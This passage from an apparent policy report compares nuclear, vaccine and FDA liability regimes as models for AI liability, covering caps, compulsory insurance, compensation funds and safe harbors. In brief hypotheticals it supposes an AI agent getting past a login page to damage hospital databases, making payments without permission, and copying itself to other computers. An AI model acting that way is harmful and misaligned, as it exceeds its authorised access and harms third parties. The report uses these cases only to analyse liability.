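| Harm to the public | Site's insurers | Owner of each of the 95 reactors, per reactor | Left for Congress to deal with |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | 0 | 0 |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $47 million | 0 |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $100 million | 0 |
| $90 billion | $500 million | $166 million | $74 billion |

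To protect the owners' finances, the law limits retrospective premiums to about $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. If claims come in faster, the NRC must ask Congress to advance the money or, if Congress has authorized it, borrow from the Treasury, and the owners repay it with interest. When claims look likely to exceed the cap, early claims could use up the money before people whose cancers appear twenty years later can file, so a federal court must approve a distribution plan before more than 15 percent of the money is paid out.

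If damages exceed the cap, the U.S. Code commits Congress to review the accident and do whatever is necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation to the public." The president must send Congress a compensation plan within 90 days of a court finding that claims may exceed the cap. Congress could then use public money or tax reactor owners. But nobody has set any money aside, and one Congress can't force a later one to pay, so victims left unpaid because of the cap can't enforce the commitment in court.

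The federal government used to carry much more of the risk. Congress created the shared layer in 1975, capped at $5 million per reactor, and reduced the government's share as the private money grew. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the private layers reached $560 million and the federal guarantee for large reactors effectively ended. In 1988 Congress raised the retrospective premium to $63 million, which took the total above $7 billion. Arceneaux and colleagues report that by 2021, the private funds available for an American accident exceeded those of the next ten countries combined.

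Reactors under 100 megawatts still operate under terms close to those of 1957. Their owners buy at most $74 million of insurance and don't join the shared layer, and the government covers the rest up to $560 million. A proposed NuScale plant with six small reactors would need only one such policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The government therefore gives the most support to the newest designs, which have the shortest safety records.

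### Claims without proof of fault

In 1957 many states would have required a victim of a nuclear accident to prove negligence. Congress changed this in 1966 for what it called an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, meaning an accident that the NRC finds has released substantial radiation beyond the site and has caused, or probably will cause, substantial damage there. After such a finding, operators have to give up most of their legal defenses, which in practice makes them strictly liable. They can't argue that they were careful, that the victim was careless, or that a claim is too old if the victim sued within three years of learning about the injury and its cause. The victim has to prove only that they were harmed, that the released material caused the harm, and how much money the harm cost them.

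Victims also don't have to work out which company was to blame. The operator's insurance covers anybody who turns out to be liable, including the reactor's designer and the supplier of a faulty valve, so a victim can claim from the operator. This arrangement, which lawyers call channeling, reduces litigation and means insurers don't have to commit money to several companies' policies for the same accident. But a designer whose mistake causes a meltdown doesn't pay for the harm to the public, even if only the designer could have prevented the meltdown.

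Proving causation remains hard because a cancer caused by radiation usually looks like any other. A presidential commission recommended in 1990 that claimants be paid in proportion to the probability that the accident made them ill. Congress held hearings on the idea but took no further action.

The NRC has never declared an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, and it declined to do so even after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Without that declaration, a victim may still have to show that the operator fell below a standard of care. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, most federal courts have taken that standard from the NRC's radiation dose limits, although other NRC rules require operators to keep doses as low as they reasonably can. An operator that stays within the limits therefore has something close to a compliance defense. This makes the law more predictable, but it also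 gives a jury no reason to ask whether a cheap extra precaution would have helped.

The Supreme Court had earlier given juries more discretion. Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma that made plutonium fuel. In November 1974, tests found plutonium on her and in her apartment, and she died in a car crash days later. Her father sued over the contamination, and a jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. Kerr-McGee argued that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, so a state court couldn't punish the company for how it ran the plant. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected this argument 5–4. The Price-Anderson Act didn't apply to the incident, but the majority concluded from the Act's history that Congress had expected state tort law to operate alongside federal licensing.

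Four years later, Congress barred courts from awarding punitive damages against a company if the federal government would have to pay under an indemnity agreement. It's still unclear whether this protects every operator with such an agreement or applies only when federal money would actually be used, and the NRC has asked Congress to settle the question.

### What the cap has cost so far

Three Mile Island is still the largest American nuclear accident. When Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, insurers were already there to cover their living expenses. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses. Residents who sued over cancers they blamed on the accident mostly lost because they couldn't prove they had received enough radiation. By the time the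 last case ended in 2003, the insurers had paid about $71 million, including $42 million in compensation and $29 million in expenses. They had $140 million of coverage available, so other reactor owners paid nothing.

The Act has provided quick payment for modest claims, but no American accident has ever reached the shared layer, so the cap is untested. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that if the same thing happened at an American plant, and each reactor counted as a separate accident, the cap would be $47.8 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about the remaining damage.

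Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators don't have to insure against harm above it. Economists have tried to estimate the subsidy's value by calculating the harm expected above the cap in an average year. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell used the premiums insurers charged for the coverage they sold to estimate a yearly subsidy of $60 million per reactor before 1982 and $22 million after the 1988 amendments. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000, less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. Leaving out the pre-1982 figure, these estimates imply a total subsidy of $57 million to $2.1 billion a year across 95 reactors.

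The estimates differ so much because they depend on very rare accidents. Arceneaux and colleagues give a 5 percent probability of a core-damage accident over ten years. If that figure covers the whole fleet, as it appears to, the chance is about 1 in 19,000 per reactor per year. If every such accident did $90 billion of harm, the expected harm above a $16.3 billion cap would be about $3.9 million per reactor per year. If only one in ten were that bad, because the containment building usually limited the release of radiation, the figure would be about $390,000. There have been too few meltdowns to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

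Victims also lose less from the cap than calling the whole amount a subsidy implies, because even without a cap, a utility that caused $90 billion of harm would go bankrupt long before it had paid. In an accident that costs $10 billion, victims are probably better off under Price-Anderson than under uncapped liability for a single company, since they can collect from the whole industry.

### Whether operators stayed careful

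The same liability cap applies to an operator that has neglected its plant and one that goes well beyond the safety rules. A federal judge in North Carolina thought this would encourage irresponsibility and struck the cap down in 1977, in a case brought by people who lived near two plants that Duke Power was building.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the cap was a rational way to encourage private companies to build reactors, and that Congress's promise to act after a disaster was a fair substitute for suing a utility that might be unable to pay. On safety, the Court noted that the cap left federal licensing as strict as before and that an accident would do great damage to the utility itself.

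The Three Mile Island accident confirmed that last point a year later. Cleaning up the reactor took about 12 years and cost about $973 million, almost fourteen times what the insurers paid in claims and expenses. The owner also lost a nearly new reactor. Even if the law had excused the company from every claim by the public, it would still have had a strong financial reason to avoid the accident.

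In theory, retrospective premiums also give reactor owners a reason to police each other. After a $10 billion accident, every owner would owe $100 million for each of its reactors, whether or not it caused the accident. The company responsible would therefore pay for very little of the harm to the public, and the other owners would pay for most of it.

Nuclear operators police each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up in December 1979. INPO sends teams to inspect plants, rates them, and circulates lessons from equipment failures and near misses. Its reports are confidential, which encourages operators to be candid but makes INPO hard for outsiders to judge. Trout relies on two studies that found INPO very effective, Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* and a 2022 study by J. E. Gudgel. The best-known example is Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania,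 which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut down in 1987 after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had been warning the company's managers for years. It finally took its complaints to the company's board and the NRC, and the two top executives lost their jobs.

Safety improved in the years that followed. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from around seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by the end of the 1990s. But all American operators joined INPO, so there is no comparison group. The NRC also rewrote many of its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies learned that a plant that rarely shuts down makes more money. INPO probably contributed to the improvement, but it's hard to say how much.

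The evidence that shared premiums caused the improvement is weaker still. Owners had been liable for each other's accidents since 1975, but they created INPO only after Three Mile Island had frightened the public and put the whole industry at risk of much tougher regulation. The premium, at most $5 million per reactor, was a small concern by comparison. Insurance seems to have helped more through a different policy. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a company owned by the utilities, insures their plants against damage. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums.

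Inspectors and insurers have also missed serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. Neither the NRC nor INPO had caught it. The operator later admitted that its employees had misled the NRC about the lid's condition and agreed to pay $28 million.

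### Proposals for AI

Trout's proposal is the closest to the nuclear model. It would make developers of the most capable AI models strictly liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Lawmakers might define these events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or the target, such as a power grid. Only the developer would owe victims compensation, as only the operator does after a reactor accident. The proposal would cap liability well above what the developer could pay by itself and require the developer to carry insurance.

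Compulsory insurance would help with a developer that thinks the danger is imaginary. The developer would have to pay a premium now, based on the insurer's estimate of the risk, whether or not an accident ever happens.

Trout argues that a cap far above about $200 billion would mostly make companies do less, without making them more careful. Whether that is true depends on which precautions are available. Take the earlier example of a $500 million precaution that makes a $1 trillion accident 0.1 percentage points less likely. If the insurer covers losses up to $200 billion and prices them accurately, the precaution saves only $200 million in premiums, so the developer skips it. With a cap above $500 billion, the developer would take it. Private insurers might not sell that much coverage, and Trout expects government to back the risks they can't.

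A second group of researchers would make developers earn the cap. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) calls for AI companies to document how they find and handle risks, and suggests that a federal body could certify the ones that do it well. Citing Price-Anderson, the paper argues that liability caps can encourage companies to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily. The nuclear law works a little differently, because reactor operators follow safety standards to keep their licenses, and the cap isn't a reward for following them. A cap in exchange for certification is much closer to the safe harbors that AI bills offer, except that victims could still collect something.

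The paper also shows why certification would be difficult. It attributes the Fukushima disaster partly to Japanese nuclear officials' habit of overlooking uncomfortable facts while following formal procedures. The paper calls for certified companies to engage with risks in earnest. But a certifier mostly sees documents, and a company that has stopped asking hard questions can still produce very good documents.

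In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes strict liability for developers of AI systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of uncontrollable AI. Developers could earn relief from strict liability by building systems that are demonstrably more limited and easier to control. The most dangerous systems would also need extensive safety guarantees before release.

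Aguirre's safe harbor would reward a company for building something less dangerous, whereas most safe harbors reward it for testing and documenting whatever it has decided to build. Negligence law rarely covers the choice of what to build, so the proposal would fill a gap. Deciding which systems qualify would be hard, because a model that only answers questions can become fairly autonomous once a customer connects it to other software and lets it run, and the developer may not know.

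The institute's own model bill has no such exit, at least in its published summary. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), released in July, would make developers strictly liable when a frontier model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does at least $1 billion of property damage. A series of smaller harms would count if it reached one of these totals within a year. The bill would cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that released a model's weights, the numbers that let others run and modify the model, would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

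Like Price-Anderson, the model bill concentrates liability on one kind of company, in this case the developer. It exempts cloud providers, end users and businesses that deploy an AI model, and voids contracts that would make them cover the developer's losses. But the summary mentions no cap, required insurance or safe harbor. The bill is roughly the opposite of Illinois SB 3444, which would protect developers that publish safety information from suits over catastrophic harm.

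The institute itself warns that one failure could do more damage than any insurer can cover, and without compulsory insurance the bill would do little to deter developers with too few assets to pay damages. The bill would give the richest developers a much stronger reason to be careful than it would give those most likely to be reckless with borrowed money.

### What an AI insurer could see

The earlier safe-harbor example also shows what compulsory insurance might do. Under strict liability alone, the developer with $3 billion took neither the $20 million checkable precaution nor the $15 million uncheckable one. Now suppose the developer must insure against the full $10 billion in harm from an accident, for a premium equal to the expected harm.

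If the insurer can see only the checkable precaution, taking it cuts the premium from $100 million to $60 million, so the developer takes it. It skips the uncheckable one because that wouldn't lower the premium. The chance of an accident falls from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, the same as under the voluntary shield, but now the victims get paid. If the insurer can see both precautions, the developer takes both and the chance falls to 0.3 percent.

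Full insurance could make a richer developer less careful, though. A developer with $8 billion takes both precautions when it has to pay the damages itself. Once fully insured, it would drop the one the insurer can't check. Insurers usually deal with this problem through a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the customer pays. In this example, the deductible would have to exceed $5 billion to make that precaution worthwhile. The richer developer could afford that, but the smaller one would go bankrupt first. The effect of insurance on safety therefore depends heavily on whether insurers can learn which precautions work and tell whether a developer is taking them.

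Weil objects that the nuclear comparison fails here. Nuclear engineers had a good idea which precautions worked, so the government could require them and lose little by capping liability. Nobody knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably safe. Developers would have to discover the precautions first, and a cap would reduce their incentive to look for them.

Engineers in 1957 knew less than this suggests. The first full study of the probability of reactor accidents didn't appear until 1975. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Regulators had worried mostly about large pipes breaking and had paid much less attention to operator error. The industry learned much of what it knows about safety by running reactors and sharing its mistakes. Still, engineers understood the physics well enough to put a strong building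 around the reactor, and at Three Mile Island it held. The equivalent for an AI agent that can copy itself to other computers isn't obvious.

Trout replies instead that insurers would pay to find out. Nuclear insurers had no history of catastrophic accidents to calculate from, so they modeled how accidents could happen and sent engineers to inspect plants. Insurers often skip this work because competitors can copy the results and customers who dislike the advice can leave. Catastrophic AI insurance would probably need a single pool, as nuclear insurance does, and customers would have to buy it. Trout therefore expects insurers to fund safety research, monitor developers and lobby for stricter rules.

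The nuclear record supports this only in part. ANI inspects plants and recommends improvements, but Arceneaux and colleagues, drawing largely on ANI's own account, say that nuclear insurers must rely on judgment because they can't calculate the odds. Nuclear insurers also cover only plants that the NRC has already licensed and continues to inspect. An AI insurer would have no such regulator to rely on. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers would do much to make AI safer. Trout doesn't expect insurance to replace regulation.

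An insurer's power to enforce its advice would come from the law. A nuclear operator that loses its insurance can't keep its license. If an AI developer could release a model without insurance and pay only a modest fine, it could easily ignore the insurer's recommendations. If insurance were a condition of release, the insurance pool would in effect decide which models reach the public. That would be a lot of power for a private monopoly, though some people would welcome it, and an insurer worries about the losses it has to pay, which stop at the policy limit.

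Sharing the risk among developers would also be harder. The nuclear plan includes 95 reactors, while only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. Five developers would each have to pay about $3.2 billion after somebody else's accident to raise the same $15.8 billion. That might give them a strong interest in each other's safety. But most utilities had their own territories when they founded INPO, so they didn't lose business by helping a neighbor. AI developers compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers look through their failed tests.

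The biggest difference between the two industries may be that a meltdown destroys the operator's own reactor, while an AI agent that wrecks thirty hospitals' databases leaves the developer's models and data centers intact. The developer could be selling a corrected version within days. It would lose some customers and might face new regulation, but liability to third parties makes up a larger share of its potential losses than of a utility's. The same cap would therefore weaken an AI developer's incentive to take care more than it weakened a utility's.

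Any cap also leaves open who bears the harm above it. For nuclear power, Congress at least decided that the country needed the electricity. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions whether the public should underwrite AI companies' risks in the same way, when their products are less clearly a public good. Many victims might also live in other countries, and a promise from Congress would be worth even less to them.

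## Vaccines: a compensation fund in place of most lawsuits

The nuclear law limits what victims can collect in court. For childhood vaccines, Congress decided in 1986 to keep most injured people out of court. They apply to a federal fund instead, don't have to prove fault, and give up their right to sue if they accept the money.

### Why Congress acted

Whooping cough (pertussis) once killed about 4,000 Americans a year, most of them infants. After vaccination became routine, it killed about 12 a year. Parents' worries shifted from the disease to the vaccine, which doctors gave in a combined shot for diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP). Families blamed the shot for seizures and brain damage. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), DTP manufacturers faced nine lawsuits between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American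 manufacturers stopped making the vaccine. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales, and when it had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of vaccine.

Lederle, like the reactor builders, had a reason to exaggerate. But two vaccine manufacturers had already left the business, while the reactor builders had only said they would stay out of theirs. Vaccines also fit the economic argument for a shield unusually well, because they protect people who never took them and so are worth much more to society than the manufacturer earns. Families, for their part, complained that suing was slow and expensive even when the vaccine had caused the injury. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 offered something to both manufacturers and families.

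### One claim, from petition to lawsuit

Hannah Bruesewitz was six months old when her pediatrician gave her a DTP shot in April 1992. She began having seizures within a day and had more than 100 over the next month. Her doctors diagnosed a seizure disorder and developmental delay. In April 1995 her parents filed a petition with the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. Such petitions are against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, so the manufacturer takes no part.

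The family submits medical records, and government medical staff review them. Justice Department lawyers then file the government's position. If the lawyers dispute the claim, a special master decides it. Special masters are court officers who work much like judges, without a jury. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026), they first decide whether the family is entitled to compensation and then how much.

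The easiest way to win compensation is through the Vaccine Injury Table, a federal list of vaccines, the injuries associated with each, and when each injury should appear. For flu vaccines, for example, the Table lists Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, if it begins 3 to 42 days after the shot. If a claimant's injury matches the Table, the vaccine is presumed to have caused it unless the government proves that something else did. Other claimants must show causation through a plausible medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing. That is still easier than a lawsuit, because they don't have to show that the vaccine was defective.

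The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) narrowed the Table's entries for DTP a month before the Bruesewitzes filed their claim. A special master rejected the claim in December 2002, more than seven years after they filed. The fund still paid $126,800 for their legal fees and costs, because it covers reasonable fees even for losing claims if the family filed in good faith and with a reasonable basis.

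If the family had won, the fund would have paid for Hannah's medical care, special education and lost future earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It pays $250,000 for a death and never pays punitive damages. Congress hasn't raised either $250,000 figure since 1986, although prices have roughly tripled. The money comes from an excise tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, according to the American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*. A measles, mumps and rubella shot is therefore taxed $2.25.

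A claimant can reject the special master's decision and sue the manufacturer, or withdraw and sue if the special master takes longer than 240 days. The Act limits these lawsuits. A manufacturer that followed federal rules usually doesn't owe punitive damages, and a plaintiff who says its warnings were inadequate generally needs clear and convincing evidence that the manufacturer was negligent or hid something. The Bruesewitzes rejected the decision and sued in 2005, arguing that Lederle should have sold a vaccine with a safer design.

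### The Supreme Court closes off design claims

The Act protects manufacturers from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper warnings. The Bruesewitzes argued that a side effect is unavoidable only if nobody could have designed a safer vaccine that worked as well. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for six justices, disagreed. He reasoned that a different design could always have avoided a particular side effect, so Congress must have meant to take the design as given. Families can still sue over a contaminated batch or a missing warning, but not over the design.

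Scalia also thought a jury would have no standard to apply. The safest vaccine may be less effective, and neither the Act nor the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how much protection against disease a manufacturer should give up for fewer side effects.

Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result, pointed out that such suits would come mostly from people who had failed to persuade a special master, often because the vaccine hadn't caused the injury. Government lawyers had told the Court that 99.8 percent of successful claimants accepted their awards, so manufacturers would face juries mainly in the weakest cases.

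Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, wrote in dissent that the decision left a "regulatory vacuum." No federal law requires a manufacturer to improve a vaccine as science advances. The FDA checks whether the design a company submits is safe and effective, not whether the company could have made a better one. Most childhood vaccines have only one or two manufacturers, so competition does little to force improvements. Scalia replied that the Act directs HHS to promote safer vaccines, and that Congress was free to choose a substitute that worked differently from lawsuits.

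### What took the place of design lawsuits

Vaccine manufacturers work under much closer supervision than most companies. The FDA must license each vaccine before a company can sell it, and the license specifies how the company must make the vaccine and what warnings it must carry. More than 90 regulations govern production, down to a factory's plumbing and ventilation, and a manufacturer that breaks one can lose its legal protection as well as its license. Most of this system existed long before the Act, so manufacturers didn't take it on in exchange for the shield.

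The Act added a requirement that doctors and manufacturers tell the government about certain health problems that follow vaccination. It also led to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects these reports. A report doesn't show that the vaccine caused the problem, so researchers check suspicious patterns against the medical records of large health care organizations.

This surveillance has detected a problem at least once with a vaccine that the FDA had already approved. In 1999, less than a year after the first rotavirus vaccine went on sale, VAERS received 15 reports of infants with a dangerous bowel blockage. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told doctors to stop using the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October, whereas a lawsuit would have taken years to get it off the market.

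Federal officials can also choose the safer of two existing designs. The CDC's advisers did so in 1999 when they recommended replacing the oral polio vaccine, which was paralyzing about eight Americans a year, with an injected one. Officials have a harder time making a company invent something better. Japan switched in 1981 to a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects, but the FDA didn't license one for American infants until 1996. Supporters and opponents of the liability shield can both cite that example. Manufacturers improved the vaccine after 1986, but the Supreme Court didn't rule out design lawsuits until 2011, so fear of those lawsuits may have been part of the reason.

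Congress had also told HHS to set up a task force on safer childhood vaccines. The task force stopped work in 1998, and HHS didn't reinstate it until 2025. That 27-year gap supports Sotomayor's view, because a manufacturer can't put off responding to a lawsuit for that long.

### The program's record

People had filed about 30,100 petitions by August 1, 2026, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the part of HHS that runs the program. Of the 26,670 petitions decided so far, half led to compensation. The success rate used to be much lower. In fiscal years 2011 and 2012, the program dismissed more than 4,300 petitions, mostly from families who believed vaccines had caused autism. In fiscal 2025, it compensated 80 percent. About 60 percent of compensation comes from settlements in which HHS doesn't conclude that the vaccine caused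 the injury.

Awards are rare compared with the number of doses given. For petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, HRSA's figures work out to about two compensated claims per million doses, although its summary gives the rate as one per million.

The fund has paid out $5.67 billion, including about $650 million for lawyers' fees and costs. That is 13 cents for each dollar that reached claimants, far below the dollar or more that Shavell reported for lawsuits. The gap is smaller than it looks, because Congress pays separately for the special masters, the government's lawyers and its medical reviewers. Legal costs have also grown relative to awards. In fiscal 2025 they came to 45 cents per dollar, partly because the average award had fallen from about $926,000 in 2000 to $138,000. Most petitions now concern flu shots, many of them given to adults, and a small claim can take as much legal work as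 a large one.

Delays are a bigger problem. Congress told special masters to decide each petition within 240 days, but the average one takes two to three years. The law allows only eight special masters, and more than 3,400 petitions were pending on September 30, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026).

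If the program misses its deadline for deciding a petition, the claimant can leave and sue, and some lawyers now plan on this. Hundreds of people have sued Merck over Gardasil, its vaccine against human papillomavirus, and most of them went through the program first. The chief special master found that one lawyer had filed and then withdrawn about 320 petitions, and refused to pay that lawyer's fees in a case filed as a formality. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that people who file their petitions too late for the program can't sue Merck either.

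### A broader shield and a worse fund

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 lets the HHS secretary protect the makers of vaccines, drugs and devices used against a pandemic or similar threat from liability. The protection covers "all claims for loss," including claims about design, with a narrow exception for willful misconduct. Injured people can apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which handles claims over COVID-19 vaccines.

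| | Vaccine program | Countermeasures program |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Special master, with appeals to federal courts | HRSA staff, with no appeal to a court |
| Deadline to file for an injury | Three years from the first symptom | One year from using the product |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Claimant's lawyer | Fund usually pays | Claimant pays |
| Right to sue | After a decision or 240 days, on limited grounds | Only for willful misconduct |
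| Share of decided claims found eligible | 50% | 2% |

By June 1, 2026, the countermeasures program had decided 8,004 claims and paid 90 of them, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Seventy-three percent of the denials went to people who missed the deadline or didn't submit the required medical records, so the program didn't rule on whether the product had caused their injuries. Many of the unpaid claims may still have been unfounded. The program pays only for losses that other insurance doesn't cover, and its payments can be tiny. HRSA (2025) lists one of $30.93 for a case of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

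Some of this was bad luck. MedPage Today's *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* (2024) reports that the program received 491 claims in its first decade and then 13,333 because of COVID-19. HRSA officials blamed the surge in claims and a shortage of resources for nearly all of the program's difficulties, according to *COVID-19* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. But the law's design matters too. If the ordinary vaccine program is too slow or pays too little, manufacturers may face lawsuits, so they have a reason to want it to work. Under the PREP Act, they lose almost nothing if the fund works badly.

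### Who controls the Table

HRSA acknowledges that conditions go on the Table for policy reasons as well as scientific ones. HHS added shoulder injuries in 2017, issued a rule removing them in January 2021, and then rescinded that rule. The current secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., founded an anti-vaccine group, and journalists have speculated that he might add autism. If HHS added a common condition that vaccines don't cause, the government would have to disprove causation in every matching case, and the fund could run out of money. Opponents could challenge such a change in court.

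The Congressional Research Service's *CDC’s Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* explains that HHS must also add a vaccine to the program when the CDC recommends it for routine use in children. Changes to those recommendations can therefore affect the shield. In January 2026, the CDC stopped recommending several vaccines for all children, including those for flu and rotavirus. In March, a federal court blocked key parts of the change.

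In October Kennedy began a new effort to document vaccine injuries, including a proposal to pay doctors for reporting them to VAERS (The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*). Paying doctors should increase the number of reports even if injuries don't increase, which would make it harder to spot a real problem by comparing reports from different years.

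Congress may also move some claims out of the countermeasures program. A bipartisan House bill introduced in July would update the vaccine program and open it to people with pending COVID-19 vaccine claims, according to *New Bipartisan Legislation to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation* (Office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett, 2026).

### Which AI harms could go in a table

The Vaccine Injury Table works because medical records show who received which vaccine and when, and because researchers can compare millions of people who received the same vaccine. A similar table for AI injuries would need comparable records and injuries that follow soon after a recognizable event.

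The hospital's case from the first section is a good candidate for the table. An entry might cover an AI agent that gets past a login page and damages a database within 24 hours. The hospital would submit its server logs, and the fund would pay for repairs. If the whole industry paid into the fund, the hospital might not have to find out whose agent it was. The table could also cover payments an agent made without permission.

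Suicide after long conversations with a chatbot would be much harder to cover with a table. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 heavy users would die by suicide in a given year anyway, and that the chatbot causes one more death. If the table presumed causation, the fund would compensate eleven families for every death that the chatbot caused. If families had to show that the chatbot was more likely than not the cause, none could do so with these statistics alone, since the chance in each case is only 1 in 11. Chat logs might help to tell the cases apart, but somebody would have to read them and decide each case, and a table is supposed to avoid that slow work.

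Defamation is also a poor fit for a compensation fund, because somebody has to decide whether the statement was false. Catastrophes are too expensive for one. The vaccine fund has paid less than $6 billion in 38 years, and a single accident in the earlier example costs $10 billion.

An AI table would also go out of date quickly. Lederle's DTP vaccine won approval in 1948 and stayed on the market for half a century. AI models change far more often, so the evidence behind an entry might come from systems nobody uses anymore.

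### Who would pay, and what would keep developers careful

Tran finds substantial support among scholars for no-fault compensation for AI harms, because causation is hard to prove and many companies may share responsibility. Scholars disagree more about who should pay. Tran worries that a government-backed fund would let AI companies keep their profits while the public covers the losses, and thinks the case for public money is stronger where the government itself deploys the system or helps develop it.

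An industry tax would avoid much of that problem, but vaccines are easier to tax than AI. One dose of a vaccine is much like another, but a million harmless chatbot answers may carry less risk than one agent with access to a hospital's records. A tax on the amount of text a model produces would therefore charge the wrong companies. A tax on revenue would miss people who download a free model and run it themselves. Customers would probably pay much of any tax. Sotomayor noted that the listed price of a vaccine already includes the excise tax, so manufacturers lose money only if the higher price reduces sales.

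A fund can compensate people well but do little to deter carelessness. If the developer in the earlier example pays a flat tax and nobody can sue it, neither the checkable nor the uncheckable precaution saves it money, so it takes neither and the chance of an accident stays at 1 percent. The voluntary shield at least led some developers to take the checkable precaution.

The fund could fix this by paying the victim first and then charging the developer for part of the cost. In the example, both precautions become worthwhile once the developer has to repay at least half of a $10 billion loss, provided it has the $5 billion. The hospital wouldn't have to wait while the fund and the developer argued about repayment, although the fund would need to know whose agent caused the loss. The Vaccine Act gives its fund a limited version of this power. After paying a claimant, the fund can take over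 that person's right to sue the manufacturer and recover up to the amount it paid. But it can't recover for a bad design, because the claimant couldn't have sued for one.

That restriction would matter far more for AI. People can still sue vaccine manufacturers over contaminated batches and inadequate warnings. Copies of an AI model are normally identical, so there is rarely a bad batch, and a hospital that never chose to use the agent had no chance to read a warning. Most serious claims would be about design, such as how the developer trained the agent and what it let the agent do. A rule like the one in *Bruesewitz* would bar nearly all of these claims.

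Something else would then have to push developers toward safer designs. The vaccine system relies on a regulator that can refuse a license, doctors who must report problems, and researchers who can check those reports against independent records. Federal regulators had been approving vaccines for about 40 years when Congress passed the Act, whereas AI developers would get their shield before anyone had built an equivalent system.

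## FDA approval: when meeting a federal standard blocks a lawsuit

The vaccine law included a compensation fund, but Congress created no such fund for ordinary drugs and medical devices. When FDA approval blocks a lawsuit over one of these products, the injured person usually gets nothing from the manufacturer. Approval blocks a lawsuit when federal law preempts, or displaces, the state law behind it. The Supreme Court has ruled on this kind of preemption repeatedly since 1996, and its decisions have depended on how carefully the FDA reviewed the product and how free the manufacturer was to make it safer.

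Preemption can be express or implied. It is express when a clause in a federal statute forbids certain state rules. The medical device law, for example, has a clause that bars states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Preemption is implied when no clause settles the question but a court finds that state and federal law conflict, either because a company can't obey both or because the state's rule would defeat Congress's purpose. The law on prescription drugs has no preemption clause, so drug manufacturers have to prove a conflict.

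### Two Medtronic devices

Before 1976 a company could sell a new medical device without FDA approval. Congress changed that after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, caused serious infections and several deaths. Manufacturers of new high-risk devices now need premarket approval, which requires reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. FDA staff spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application, according to the Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). But a manufacturer could skip this review by showing that its device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale before 1976. That alternative, called the 510(k) process, took about 20 hours. By 1983, roughly 1,000 of the 1,100 new high-risk devices had reached the market that way.

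Medtronic used the 510(k) shortcut in 1982 for a pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. Lora Lohr received one in 1987. Her pacemaker failed three years later, probably because of a defect in the lead, and she needed emergency surgery. Medtronic argued that federal law blocked her suit. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the 510(k) process focuses on "equivalence, not safety," and a new device can be equivalent to a dangerous old one. When the FDA cleared the lead, it wrote to Medtronic that the clearance did "not in any way denote official FDA approval."

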